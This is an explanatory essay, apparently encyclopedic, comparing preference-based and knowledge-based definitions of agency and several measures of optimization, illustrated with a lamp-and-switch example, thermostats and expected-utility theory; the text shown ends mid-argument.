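# Must an optimizing agent have preferences, or only knowledge? Two ways of defining agency

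## Two definitions of an agent that shapes its environment

In philosophy, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings. People and animals are the standard examples, but the term also covers firms, robots, computer programs and sometimes thermostats. A definition of agency has to distinguish these systems from rivers and falling rocks, which also change their surroundings. Two proposals have been especially influential. According to one, an agent prefers some results to others and acts accordingly. According to the other, an agent's actions reflect how they affect the world, whether or not it has preferences.

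The two proposals disagree about whether a system that shapes its environment must care how things turn out, or whether knowing what its actions do is enough. In everyday cases they mostly identify the same systems as agents, because a system that knows how to bring about outcomes usually prefers some of them to others. They give different answers for systems that have only the preference or only the knowledge.

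### Terms and definitions

The environment is everything outside a system that the system's actions can affect. Its state at time $t$ is $s_t$. If the system takes action $a_t$, the next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where the rule $f$ is called the dynamics. A policy is the rule that determines a system's actions from its observations. An outcome is a state or history of the environment that those actions can bring about. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes ranked higher. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action.

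A world model is information in a system that could be used to predict the environment's dynamics. Many world models are learned networks that nobody can read directly, but some are plain lists of rules. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a program that builds such a list by experiment. The program edits one field of a record, such as the quantity on an order line, and looks for changes it did not make, such as a new total. Each rule pairs a condition with the change that follows. The list is enough to predict the effect of an edit, but it doesn't record whether that effect would be welcome, so an honest clerk and an embezzler could use the same list.

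With these terms, each proposal fits in a sentence.

- Preference-based definition: an agent is a system whose actions are selected for how their outcomes rank in some ordering.
- Knowledge-based definition: an agent is a system whose actions depend on how actions lead to outcomes, whatever the outcomes are worth to it.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* is a clear source for the first definition. It uses "agent" for anything that acts in an environment, including the wind and a lamp, and then singles out purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others and try to bring about the ones they prefer. It argues that an agent without preferences does not care where it ends up, so it does not matter what the agent does. The section *Agent Design Space* says that the only reason to choose one action over another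 is a more desirable outcome.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is a leading example of the second kind of definition. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its explanation mentions outcomes that the agent finds desirable, so it does not reject preferences, but its test for agency is whether the system would adapt.

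### A lamp and three machines

A small example shows how the definitions differ. A room has one lamp and one switch. The switch is wired either straight (up is on, down is off) or crossed (up is off, down is on). The two wirings are equally likely, and the switch looks the same either way. A machine may move the switch any number of times, and only the lamp's final state counts.

The fixed machine has no sensor; it puts the switch up and stops. The aiming machine puts the switch up, learns the wiring by checking whether the lamp has lit, and then chooses the position that leaves the lamp on. The coin machine learns the wiring in the same way, then tosses a fair coin and sets the switch so that the lamp is on for heads and off for tails.

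| Machine | Lamp ends on, straight wiring | Lamp ends on, crossed wiring | Lamp ends on, over both wirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Aiming | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The fixed machine and the coin machine have the same score in the last column, although they have little in common. The coin machine's lamp always agrees with its coin, while the fixed machine's lamp would agree with a coin tossed beside it only half the time, by chance.

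The first column is misleading for a different reason. In a straight-wired room, the fixed machine scores 100% while knowing nothing, and its visible behaviour is the same as the aiming machine's. In both cases the switch goes up, the lamp lights, and nothing more happens. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, but they deny that it is an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Similarly, the fixed machine would not change its behaviour if the room's wiring were crossed.

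If the outcome is the lamp's final state, both definitions count the aiming machine as an agent. Under the knowledge-based definition, the coin machine is also an agent, because the position it chooses depends on what the switch does, but the fixed machine is not. Under the preference-based definition, the coin machine is not an agent, because nothing in it ranks a lit lamp above a dark one or the reverse. The fixed machine can be an agent under this definition. If its builder wanted light and chose "up" because up usually means on, its one action was selected for how the outcome ranks, though the builder did the selecting and relied on an assumption that is wrong half the time. The definition doesn't specify who must do the selecting, and *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* allows for this when it notes that an agent's preferences are often its designer's. If a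 stricter reader requires the selecting to happen inside the machine, the fixed machine fails both definitions, and they disagree only about the coin machine.

A defender of preferences can reply that the coin machine does satisfy a preference. Outcomes can be histories as well as final states, so an ordering can rank every history in which lamp and coin agree above every history in which they do not, and the coin machine satisfies that ordering perfectly. But by the same reasoning, the fixed machine perfectly satisfies a preference for raised switches, and the rock a preference for lying still. If any ordering counts, the preference-based definition excludes nothing. A useful version has to specify which orderings count, and on what evidence.

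### Three readings of "cares" and "knows"

Some of the disagreement over these verdicts arises because the claims are ambiguous. "The machine cares about light" and "the machine knows the wiring" can each be about the machine's parts, its behaviour, or the best way for an observer to describe it.

| Reading | "Cares whether the lamp is on" | "Knows the wiring" |
|---|---|---|
| Written inside the system | A stored target, "on", which the machine consults when it acts | A stored entry, "straight" or "crossed", which the machine consults when it acts |
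| Shown in behaviour | The lamp ends on under either wiring | The final position changes with the wiring when all else stays the same |
| Ascribed by an observer | Supposing that it wants light helps to predict it | Supposing that it knows the wiring helps to predict it |

All three readings are in use. Dovetail, a research group that studies the structure of agents, contrasts two of them in *Ideal agent*. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an early formal account of utility maximization, describes a pattern in a collection of separate choices, so it is purely behavioural in that sense. Dovetail instead uses "utility maximizer" to mean a structure, namely an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* fits the behavioural reading when it remarks that an agent's decisions implicitly convey its preferences. The same book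 also treats purposiveness as a modelling assumption, so a dog may be purposive for one application and not for another. This is the ascribed reading, which is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which an agent is whatever one can usefully understand as pursuing an objective.

The readings can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A machine that follows the rule "put the switch up; if the lamp stays dark, put it down" lights the lamp in every room. Judged by its behaviour, it both cares and knows, yet it need not have a separate part that stores a target or a wiring diagram. A neighbour who has only seen straight-wired rooms may credit the fixed machine with wanting light and knowing how to get it, and will predict its behaviour correctly until somebody moves it to a crossed room.

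The behavioural reading of "knows" also needs some care, because the coin machine's behaviour can hide what it knows. Suppose someone records only the wiring and the final switch position over many runs. The switch is up half the time in straight rooms and half the time in crossed rooms, so the machine seems to ignore the wiring. Adding the coin to the record shows that, after heads, the switch is always up in a straight room and always down in a crossed one. An observer may therefore be able to see what a system does with its knowledge only by also seeing what it was trying to do on that occasion.

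### Direction of fit

Philosophers of action have an older way of distinguishing knowing from caring. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys (Frost 2012, *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, reproduces the passage in full). The two lists may end up identical. If the shopper has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word is the right way to correct it.

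Later writers applied the contrast to states of mind and called it direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, should change to match the world. A desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it, as with the shopper's list.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used direction of fit to argue that action for a reason always involves desire. He reasoned that having a motivating reason consists partly in having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, which is a desire. A belief, by contrast, must fit the world, and Smith held that a single state with both directions of fit would be incoherent. If the argument is sound, knowledge alone never motivates action, and a definition of agency without preference leaves out what does.

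On Smith's account, a desire need not involve any feeling. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. To the objection that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, he replies by widening the category to "pro-attitudes". He later turned this account into something close to a test, in a 1994 formula that Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and then attack in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. According to the formula, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when its holder has a perception with the content that not *p*, while a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to bring *p* about.

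The test separates beliefs from desires in the lamp machines quite well. Suppose the aiming machine stores a wiring entry and a target. The entry reads "straight" until a trial shows otherwise, and then it changes, so it behaves as a belief. The target "on" stays the same when the lamp is dark and makes the machine move the switch to the other position, so it behaves as a desire. The fixed machine has neither. After heads, the coin machine's entry "on" also stays the same when the lamp is dark and makes the machine act, as the formula requires of a desire, but the next toss may replace it with "off". By Smith's standard, then, the coin machine has a new desire on each run but no lasting preference for light or darkness. This partly supports each side, because the machine has a goal of some kind whenever it acts, as Smith would expect, but only its ability to bring about either result carries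 over from run to run.

Sobel and Copp doubt that the test can define belief and desire. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot, dry road has a perception with the content that the road is wet, but still believes it is dry. Restricting the test to perceptions that the driver accepts as evidence would make the definition circular, because accepting something as evidence is already a belief. Desires are also a problem for the test, since a fair-weather fan wants the team to win, but the desire fades as the team starts to lose.

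Frost goes further and argues that the two directions are not symmetrical. He reads Anscombe as comparing a mistaken judgment with a mistaken performance, which is an event, rather than comparing two kinds of mental state. These objections count heavily against direction of fit as an analysis of the human mind. They matter less when the idea is applied to a machine whose circuit diagram is available, because the builder has already decided which sensor the machine relies on.

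### The thermostat, and two kinds of knowledge

A thermostat with a dial is the standard borderline case. Its owner sets the dial to 20 degrees, a sensor tracks the room's temperature, and the device turns on the heater whenever the reading falls below the setting. By Smith's test, the reading works like a belief and the setting works like a desire.

The thermostat knows the present state of the room but has no record of what the heater does, so it lacks knowledge of the dynamics. In the lamp example, a machine could know that the lamp is dark (the state) without knowing whether the switch is wired straight or crossed (the dynamics), or know the wiring without knowing whether the lamp is lit. One can still be evidence for the other, since a machine that detects a dark lamp and a lowered switch can infer that the wiring is straight. The boundary is also partly a matter of convention, because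 one could list the wiring as part of the room's state. It is convenient to count it under the dynamics because the machines cannot alter it and it determines what each of their movements does.

*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* classes the thermostat as an agent with preferences embedded in it, such as keeping a room pleasant for its occupants, even though it arguably does not know that it has them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the heater were changed to cool the room. It would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, making the room colder.

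They add that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. The two verdicts therefore conflict partly because the system's boundary is drawn in different places. If we credit the device with its designers' preferences, then to be consistent we must also credit it with their knowledge. But if the boundary stays at the plastic case, the conflict remains. The device then contains a setting that directs what it does but nothing about the heater's effect, which makes it roughly the reverse of the coin machine.

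Some writers do not choose between the definitions. According to *Agents Situated in Environments*, from the same textbook, what an agent does depends on its prior knowledge and its goals or preferences, as well as its abilities, its past experience and the stimuli it receives. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile with several dimensions, including representation of the environment and goal-directedness. A system can be strong on one of these and weak on the other. A motion-sensitive light switch is near the bottom of the scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and responds to the level of dust has a low profile but, in their view, some claim to being an agent. They describe goal-directedness as a capacity to "have or acquire" goals. The coin machine might qualify under that wording, since it acquires a goal with every toss.

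Dovetail's *Agent* uses a stricter definition, under which an agent must contain both a world model and a representation of values, as well as a boundary, input and output channels, and a mechanism that chooses actions based on the other parts. The argument for requiring a world model is informal. The same sequence of actions can improve matters in one environment and make them worse in another, so a system that reliably improves matters in many environments must be using information about which one it is in. It must therefore have some kind of model.

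For the lamp, the first half of this argument is a proof. A machine that leaves the switch in the same position under both wirings lights the lamp under exactly one of them, so any machine that scores 100% over both must end in different positions, and its behaviour depends on the wiring. The second half is less secure, because the rule "up, and if the lamp stays dark, down" also scores 100%, and people dispute whether so short a rule contains a model of anything. The converse is false, since a machine's behaviour can depend on the wiring without reliably lighting the lamp. Once the coin has landed, the coin machine's final position depends on the wiring as strictly as the aiming machine's does, but its lamp is on only half the time.

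## Measuring how far a system shapes its environment

Both definitions of agency try to explain the fact that some systems keep bringing their surroundings into states that would otherwise be rare, which an observer can check without looking inside the system. This is optimization, the movement of an environment from many starting points towards a small or highly ranked set of states. A thermostat does this to a room, and a gardener does it to a hedge. A way of measuring optimization from outside would give the two definitions a common set of facts to explain. Researchers have proposed several measures, but these give different results even for the lamp machines.

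### Counting the outcomes that rank as high

The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in *Optimization* (2008). Someone first ranks all the possible outcomes from best to worst. The score then depends on how few of them rank at least as high as the outcome that occurred:

$$\text{optimization in bits} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

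Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted possible outcomes. Only 1 in 1,024 is as good as the best one, and since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, a system that brings it about scores 10 bits. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, an outcome halfway down the ranking scores 1, and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits corresponds to about one in a million.

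Counting works only for a finite list of equally weighted outcomes. In general, the formula needs a measure, a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), uses the probabilities that outcomes would have if nothing were optimizing. A high score then means that the result would be unlikely without optimization, which is evidence that something was optimizing. But luck alone produces a score of 3 bits or more in one run out of eight. A commenter on the post added that a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against the presence of an optimizer if any optimizer that might be there would achieve at least 100 bits.

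The score also depends on the ranking. Reversing the ranking gives the 10-bit outcome a score of 0. If an observer may choose the ranking after the event, the earlier problem of the preference for raised switches returns. Thirty coin tosses produce one of about a billion possible strings, and an observer who then says the coin preferred that string can credit the coin with 30 bits. *Draft introduction to optimization* and Dovetail's *Defining optimization* both acknowledge the problem, but neither treats it as a reason to abandon the measure.

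Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat the ranking as a hypothesis and accept it only if stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is shortens the description of what happens next. John Wentworth later developed this idea into a formal link between utility and description length. The coin's supposed preference doesn't shorten the description, because naming one string of thirty tosses takes thirty bits, exactly as many as listing the tosses. The chess computer Deep Blue passes the test, because a spectator who cannot predict its moves can still predict that the game will end in one of the many positions where it has won.

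A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of 1,024 outcomes scores 9 bits whether it is nearly perfect or a disaster. A utility function would restore that information, but *Optimisation Measures* describes a flaw in one utility-based measure. Adding a terrible outcome that has no chance of occurring can make the score arbitrarily low, even though the system is unchanged.

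### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint defines optimization without the ranking, by how a system moves over time. He calls a system optimizing if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a building crew, its materials and its site form one system, which recovers from a disturbance when the crew rebuilds a wall that someone took down overnight.

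One of Flint's examples is a short program that computes the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If a programmer overwrites the current guess mid-run, the next steps correct the new value and still reach the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint says the basin of guesses that lead to the answer includes every number the computer can store, which overstates its size. With the step size he gives, a guess of 100 leads to larger and larger errors, and a guess of −1 leads to the negative root. But any guess between 0.1 and 15 works, so the example still supports his point, and he accepts that every basin has limits.

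A ball in a valley is a simple optimizing system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if somebody pushes it along the way. Flint doesn't count a satellite as an optimizing system, because a small push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the essay he contradicts this by giving a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that settles into a loop of target states. A tree clearly qualifies, because it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it off at the base.

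The tree also shows why Flint avoids asking which part of a system is the optimizer. When a robot pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley, it is fairly clear that the robot is the optimizer and the ball is what it optimizes. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. The combined system is also easy to redirect, since a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. A tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and redirecting its growth would mean altering the genetic code in all its cells.

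Flint's definition allows for degrees, because one system can withstand more and larger disturbances than another, but it doesn't produce a score in bits. A reply to the forum question *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* uses much the same standard. The Go program AlphaGo is strongly optimizer-like because it plays to win from any position. A language model without further training is less so, because a different prompt can completely change what it does.

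### Freezing the system's response

Yudkowsky's measure requires a ranking of outcomes, and Flint's requires a target. Bostock's measure requires neither. To apply it, we divide the world into a system and its environment, make a small change to one variable in the environment, and follow the effect on a later variable. We then repeat the change with the system frozen, meaning it does exactly what it would have done without the change.

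$$\text{score} = -\log_2 \left| \frac{\text{change in the later variable when the system responds}}{\text{change in the later variable when the system is frozen}} \right|$$

Suppose the temperature outdoors falls by 10 degrees. With the heating free to respond, the room cools by only 1 degree. With the heating fixed at its earlier output, the room cools by the full 10 degrees. The ratio is 1/10, so the score is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. If the heating responded the wrong way and the room cooled by 20 degrees, the score would be −1 bit. (Bostock defines the ratio for very small changes, but in a system that responds proportionally the size of the change makes no difference.)

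The calculation is the same whether or not the owner wants the room at 20 degrees, but someone must still choose where the system ends, which variable to change and which later variable to watch. A system that receives no information about the change always scores zero, because freezing it does not change what it does.

A score of zero can also be misleading. Bostock modelled a thermostat with limited power and found that it scored zero whenever the room was far from the setting. A heater already running at full power in a freezing room cannot respond if the room is slightly colder, even though it is quickly warming the room towards the target. Bostock therefore added up the effect over a range of starting temperatures. In his example, the device could change the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, so after 10 units, rooms that had started within about 10 degrees of the setting were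 all at nearly the same temperature. The total was 19.96, close to the expected 20.

### The lamp machines

Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit when the lamp ends on and 0 when it ends off, assuming a lit lamp ranks first and the two outcomes have equal weight. For Flint's definition, the starting states are the four combinations of wiring and switch position, and the target is the two combinations in which the lamp is lit. Bostock's measure needs some adaptation because a lamp cannot change by a small amount. One can swap the wiring, keep the coin toss result the same, and see whether the lamp's final state changes.

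| Machine | Average bits, with a lit lamp ranked first | Lights the lamp from every starting state | Bits, with the wiring swapped and the coin unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| Aiming | 1 | Yes | Unlimited |
| Coin | 0.5 | No | Unlimited |

The last column contains only extreme values because a lamp has just two states. If the aiming machine is frozen with the switch up, crossing the wires turns the lamp off. If it can respond, it lowers the switch and the lamp stays on, so the ratio is 0/1 and its logarithm is unbounded. The coin machine likewise moves its switch to keep the lamp in whichever state its coin selects. Crossing the wires changes the fixed machine's lamp whether or not the machine is frozen, so its score is zero.

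The measures therefore group the machines differently, and choosing a measure means choosing between the two definitions of agency. Ranking the outcomes separates the aiming machine from the other two, as the preference-based definition does if it requires a machine to select its own actions. Freezing the response separates the fixed machine from the other two, as the knowledge-based definition does.

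As before, another target or ranking would change the results in the first two columns. If the target is raised switches, the fixed machine is an optimizing system, and its basin and target are the same sizes as the aiming machine's. If the ranking puts agreement between lamp and coin first, the coin machine scores a full bit on every run. The coin machine also comes close to Flint's idea of an easily redirected system, because turning the coin over before the machine reads it reverses the lamp's final state.

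### Bottle caps, livers and rolling balls

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against defining a system as optimizing for whatever would be scarcer if the system did not exist or behaved randomly. A cap on a bottle of water keeps the water inside much more reliably than no cap would, but Filan considers it just a rigid object that some optimizer designed. If, without the cap, a water molecule were equally likely to end up in any of 1,024 bottle-sized parts of a room, finding it in the bottle would count as 10 bits of optimization, and the total over all the molecules can be very large.

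Yudkowsky can exclude the cap because "a rigid object of this shape" is a shorter description than one that mentions goals. Filan is uncomfortable with this reply because he thinks a system that pursues a goal clumsily and in complicated ways should still count as an optimizer, even if its source code makes its behavior fully predictable. *Measuring Optimization Power* concedes that the test depends on the observer, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans mechanically without needing to mention their goals.

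Flint excludes the cap for different reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and if someone moves a molecule outside, it has no tendency to return. On Bostock's measure, a perfectly rigid cap scores zero because it never moves, so freezing it changes nothing.

Filan's other example is his liver. He could not earn money without it, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking whether the liver is doing the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. Dovetail's *Optimizer* suggests a way to assign optimization to a part. If two states differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. Dovetail is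 not sure that the evidence is sufficient, and the liver suggests that it isn't, since a person's income depends in the same way on whether their liver works.

Simple attractors are harder to exclude. An attractor is a set of states towards which a system moves from everywhere nearby, such as the bottom of the valley for the ball. Flint acknowledges that his optimizing systems are essentially systems with attractors. Dovetail accepts that even very simple attractors therefore count as optimizers, and uses "agent" for the more interesting ones. Flint prefers a continuous scale running from the ball alone to the ball with a robot. In a review posted with Flint's essay, the reviewer objects that this scale leaves out learning, and says that an agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which world it is in. The aiming machine does this for a class of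 two worlds.

Bostock's measure does not exclude simple attractors either. In his simplest thermostat model, the room's temperature moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the setting at each step. A ball sinking through thick oil to the bottom of a bowl follows almost the same equation, with its velocity in place of the thermostat's output. The ball gets the same kind of score as the thermostat if an observer treats its velocity as the system and its position as the environment, but the score is zero if the observer treats the bowl as the system. An attractor does not guarantee a positive score, though. When Bostock tested the Lorenz equations, a simple model of a moving fluid, with parameters at which all three variables settle to zero, one variable had a negative score for its effect on the others.

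### Whether the target is small

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin. Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and Kumar object that many state spaces have no single natural notion of size. For example, a bull's-eye with a tenth of a dartboard's radius covers 10% of the board measured by distance from the centre, but only 1% measured by area. Hitting it therefore counts as 3.3 bits or 6.6 bits depending on the measure, and the physical facts of the throw don't determine which measure is correct.

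Measuring the target's size by its probability leads to a paradox, because a better optimizer makes its target more probable and therefore larger. Anyone who knows that the aiming machine is in the room expects the lamp to end on with probability 1. By that measure, the target is the whole space, and the machine's optimization is $-\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The four researchers conclude that the size of the target belongs to some observer's model of the system, and they are willing to accept this.

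One reader suggested instead measuring the final state's entropy, which is the uncertainty about that state in bits. A powerful optimizer would leave little uncertainty. This works for the lamp, but the problem returns for continuous quantities such as temperature. The usual formula gives a value about 0.85 bits higher in Fahrenheit than in Celsius, because there are 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees to each Celsius degree. Comparing two situations removes that difference, but not the effect of switching to a scale that stretches some temperatures more than others. The alternative formula, relative entropy, requires choosing a measure first.

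A more direct reply is to calculate the target's probability as if the agent were absent. If the wiring is unknown, the lamp would then be on with probability 1/2, and the aiming machine recovers its 1 bit. But the result depends on what else would happen without the machine. If a caretaker would have lit the lamp instead, the machine scores nothing. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, also by Filan, gives a sharper example. Filan is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unnoticed behind him stands the master Shin Jinseo, who will take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is plainly not trying to lose. A commenter replied that if Filan's only goal was for his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming. That is a fair judgment of his results, but he didn't know Shin was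 there.

Another option is to keep the agent and let it act at random. This avoids imagining the world without it, but the score depends on the list of possible actions. If the machine can put the switch up or down, random action lights the lamp half the time. If it can also cut the wire, and chooses each of the three options equally often, random action lights the lamp a third of the time. The aiming machine's score then rises from 1 bit to 1.6 bits, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

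Bostock's earlier attempt at a measure is a compromise. It keeps the system's usual mix of actions but breaks the link between those actions and the state of the environment, then compares the resulting uncertainty with the uncertainty when the link is intact. He tried this on a thermostat with three settings in a room with three temperatures. When the thermostat and room were properly matched at the start, 1.6 bits of uncertainty about the two together remained after one step. With the link broken, 2.7 bits remained, so he attributed the 1.1-bit difference to the match. Touchette and Lloyd had already proved a limit on how much such a link can contribute.

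This method again gives the aiming machine 1 bit for the lamp, because its lamp is always on with the link and on half the time without it. The fixed machine scores 0, and so does the coin machine unless the observer also records the coin. The drawback is that someone has to specify the starting probabilities. If nine rooms in ten have straight wiring, the aiming machine puts the switch up in nine runs out of ten, and its lamp is on 82% of the time even with the link broken. Its score falls to about 0.7 bits, although it still lights every lamp.

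## Defining an agent by its preferences

The measures that separate the aiming machine from the other two require an observer to rank the outcomes. In a preference-based definition, the ranking has to come from the system itself, or at least from what it does. Philosophers have long argued that anything that acts must have preferences, and mathematicians have worked out how to recover a ranking from choices, but neither is quite enough to define agency.

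### Belief, desire and reasons

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. He later explained that by "reason" he meant only the judgment of truth and falsehood. Knowing a fact that arouses neither desire nor aversion does not motivate action. The lamp's wiring is such a fact. Storing the entry "crossed" gives a machine no reason to put the switch in either position until something in the machine favours light or darkness.

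In the modern version of this view, which Sinhababu defends, action requires a desire and a belief about means and ends, but no other mental state. To flip a switch for light, for example, a person must both want light and believe that the switch will turn it on. Some opponents hold that a belief about what is good could replace the desire. David Lewis gave a formal argument against this proposal.

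Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) turned this pairing into an account of acting for a reason. One of the two claims that Speaks (2004) identifies in the account, in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, is that a person's reason for an action consists of a pro-attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A pro-attitude is anything that favours such actions, such as a want, an urge or a sense of duty. Suppose someone turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person turned on the light intentionally, because they wanted to turn it on and knew that their movement would do so, but they did not alert the burglar intentionally.

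The other claim is that the attitude and the belief cause the action. Davidson argued that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. The only difference between the two reasons seems to be that the one the person acted on caused the action.

Davidson claimed that this causation is necessary for acting intentionally, but not that it is sufficient. In a later essay, he described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that he could do so by loosening his grip. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. The desire and the belief cause the movement, but he does not let go intentionally.

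The same problem affects the phrase "selected for" in the preference-based definition. In a lamp machine, storing the target "on" might overheat a motor, which jerks the switch up and happens to light the lamp. The target caused the movement and matches the result, but nothing selected the movement for its result. Speaks mentions one remedy, which is to require that the attitude and the belief continue to guide the movement. In the lamp example, the target would then have to lead to another movement if the lamp stayed dark. But this makes the definition require that the machine's behaviour depend on what the switch does, as the other definition does.

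### Expected utility and its theorems

A desire and a belief explain a single action, but they do not settle how to weigh a likely small benefit against an unlikely large one. For that, decision theorists use expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the outcome's utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose being wet has utility 0, being dry but carrying an umbrella has 5, and being dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility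 of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

The numbers must therefore contain more information than a ranking. In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that they could. If a customer chooses tea over coffee, we learn that she ranks tea higher, but not by how much. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered this doubt in 1944 by considering choices between lotteries, as Frank Ramsey had done in a different way in 1926.

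As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, their method works like the marking of a thermometer. We pick two rewards, give the worse one utility 0 and the better one utility 1, and then look for a lottery between them that the agent likes exactly as much as some third reward. If that lottery offers a 1/5 chance of the better reward, the third reward's utility is 1/5. The method works if and only if the agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, or axioms:

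- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C ranks above B and another ranks below it.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B if the other 70% brings the same C in both cases, and likewise for other percentages.

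The textbook adds that an agent's preferences between lotteries must depend only on the overall chance of each reward, even if the prize in one lottery is a ticket for another.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known probabilities. It starts from preferences between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. We can find out whether an agent thinks the wiring is more likely to be straight or crossed by offering it a choice between two bets, one that wins a prize if the wiring is straight and one that wins the same prize if it is crossed.

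| | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Savage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Preferences between lotteries with known probabilities | Preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes |
| What follows from the axioms | A utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does | A probability function and a utility function that together rank acts as the agent does |
| Uniqueness | Utility is fixed except for its unit and zero | Probability is fixed; utility is fixed except for its unit and zero |

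Savage's stronger result needs stronger assumptions. For every outcome, there must be an act that brings it about in every state. Critics have asked what act could produce bliss for everyone even in a state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. (A third theorem, by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, avoids such acts but leaves even the probabilities partly open.)

None of these theorems shows that an agent contains a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that an agent can fit a description in terms of probabilities and utilities without having them. The same preferences also fit a description in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it does not maximize expected utility. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* therefore claims only that rational agents act as if they maximize expected utility, since they may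 not have the concept.

Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* distinguishes two interpretations of utility. Formalists hold that the only real facts are how the agent ranks its options, and that the utility function redescribes this ranking. Realists hold that the strength of a preference is a psychological fact, and that the representation theorem merely gives a reason to think a number can measure it. Davidson required that reasons help to cause actions, and only utilities as the realist understands them could do this.

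The theorems add very little for the lamp machines, which have only two outcomes. All functions that put "on" above "off" are the same apart from their unit and zero, so the numbers add nothing to the order. Wedgwood also notes that every version of the proof requires preferences over infinitely many prospects. The aiming machine never chooses between lotteries, so an observer would have to guess what it would do if offered one.

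### The rock that prefers to sit still

Even the claim that an agent acts as if it had a utility function can be empty. The rock with a preference for lying still is one case of a general argument, which has three premises:

1. An outcome can be a complete history, including everything the system itself does.
2. Any assignment of numbers to outcomes is a utility function.
3. A system maximizes a utility function if no other policy would give it a higher expected utility.

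Now take any policy $\pi$ and define a utility function on histories $h$:

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

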